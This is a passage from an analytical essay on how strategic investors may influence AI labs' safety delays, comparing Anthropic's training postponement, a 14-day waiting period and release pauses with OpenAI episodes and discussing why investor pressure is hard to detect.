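Amodei counts the time lost to competitors, while his critics at the AI Futures Project count the time before AI becomes dangerous. An investor would look first at lost sales and unused chips, as the table shows.

| Anthropic's decision | Estimated effect on dangerous capabilities | Likely cost to investors |
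|---|---|---|
| Postpone pretraining by six weeks | Two to three days | Small if the chips can serve customers; more if the next launch slips by six weeks |
| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | About two to four weeks, if Anthropic keeps doing it | Slower research, but no immediate loss of sales |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | No published estimate | Lost sales for as long as the pause lasts |

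The 14-day waiting period is only an experiment so far. The table gives a range because the AI Futures Project expects the waiting period to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. It would therefore do more for safety than the training delay, but Amazon might barely notice it, because Anthropic could still sell the model during those 14 days.

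The pause on releases is a better test of investors' patience, because Amazon and Google can't sell a model that Anthropic won't release. If the pause lasts six months while OpenAI keeps launching models, we will learn far more about these investors than we have from a training run that starts in January.

Anthropic was also unusually rich when it announced the delay. The same delay by a lab that was running out of money would be a much harder test of its investors, and none of the 2026 episodes is known to have involved such a lab.

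### Why it is hard to blame or clear investors

The most important conversations between a lab and its investors are private, and both sides have reasons to keep them that way. The lab wants to look independent, and the investor doesn't want regulators to think it controls a competitor. If Jassy had called Amodei in November to complain about the delay, the public would probably not know. Most of what is known about Microsoft's part in the 2023 crisis comes from an unusually public fight and from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

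Delays that a lab never attempts are even harder to find. Suppose a lab's managers consider ten delays in a year and drop four because they expect their investors to dislike them. The public sees six delays that no investor opposed and concludes that investors don't interfere, although the expected disapproval of investors prevented the other four. All the episodes above, apart from Altman's dismissal and the release that Anthropic considered in September, are decisions that remained after this kind of selection.

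The opposite mistake, blaming investors when a lab rushes out a model, is also common. The lab may have cloud companies among its shareholders, but it also has to worry about rivals, customers and often a government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that it is sometimes forced to act in ways that are not obvious to outsiders.

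| Decision | What investors reportedly did | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, then takes him back | Pressed for his return; Microsoft offered jobs | Staff threatened to leave and had shares to sell |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Some tried to calm the dispute; Microsoft supported Anthropic in court | Federal ban; nervous customers |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | Nothing known | Security failures; a planned listing; worried customers |
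| Anthropic considers a release before its listing | Some questioned its lead over OpenAI | OpenAI's growing sales |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses releases | Nothing known, apart from a higher share price | Protests by critics; possible new laws; competition |

Anthropic was also under pressure to be cautious. On the day it listed, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build better AI, and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. Members of Congress were preparing new restrictions. Anthropic might have delayed its model to satisfy these people, and if so, the delay is weak evidence of how well it can resist its shareholders.

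Competition is the hardest pressure to separate from investor pressure, because investors often worry about competition too. If OpenAI takes customers from Anthropic, then Anthropic's managers, Google and the public shareholders all worry about revenue. They may all want a faster release as a result, and Anthropic might well have chosen one without hearing from its investors.

Strategic investors should differ from other shareholders in some cases, though, and those cases would be the most useful to study. Google might welcome a delay by a rival lab, while a pension fund would not. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they should mind a delay more when both labs slow down. Lotz reports that on the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If both labs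 act on such proposals, the three companies could no longer offset losses in one with gains in the other.

A regulator could settle some of these questions by comparing the dates of an investor's messages with the dates on which a lab shortened or dropped a planned delay. It could also check whether labs with strategic investors abandon more delays than labs without them. The documents behind the FTC's report are too old for this, because they end almost two years before OpenAI's first training pause.
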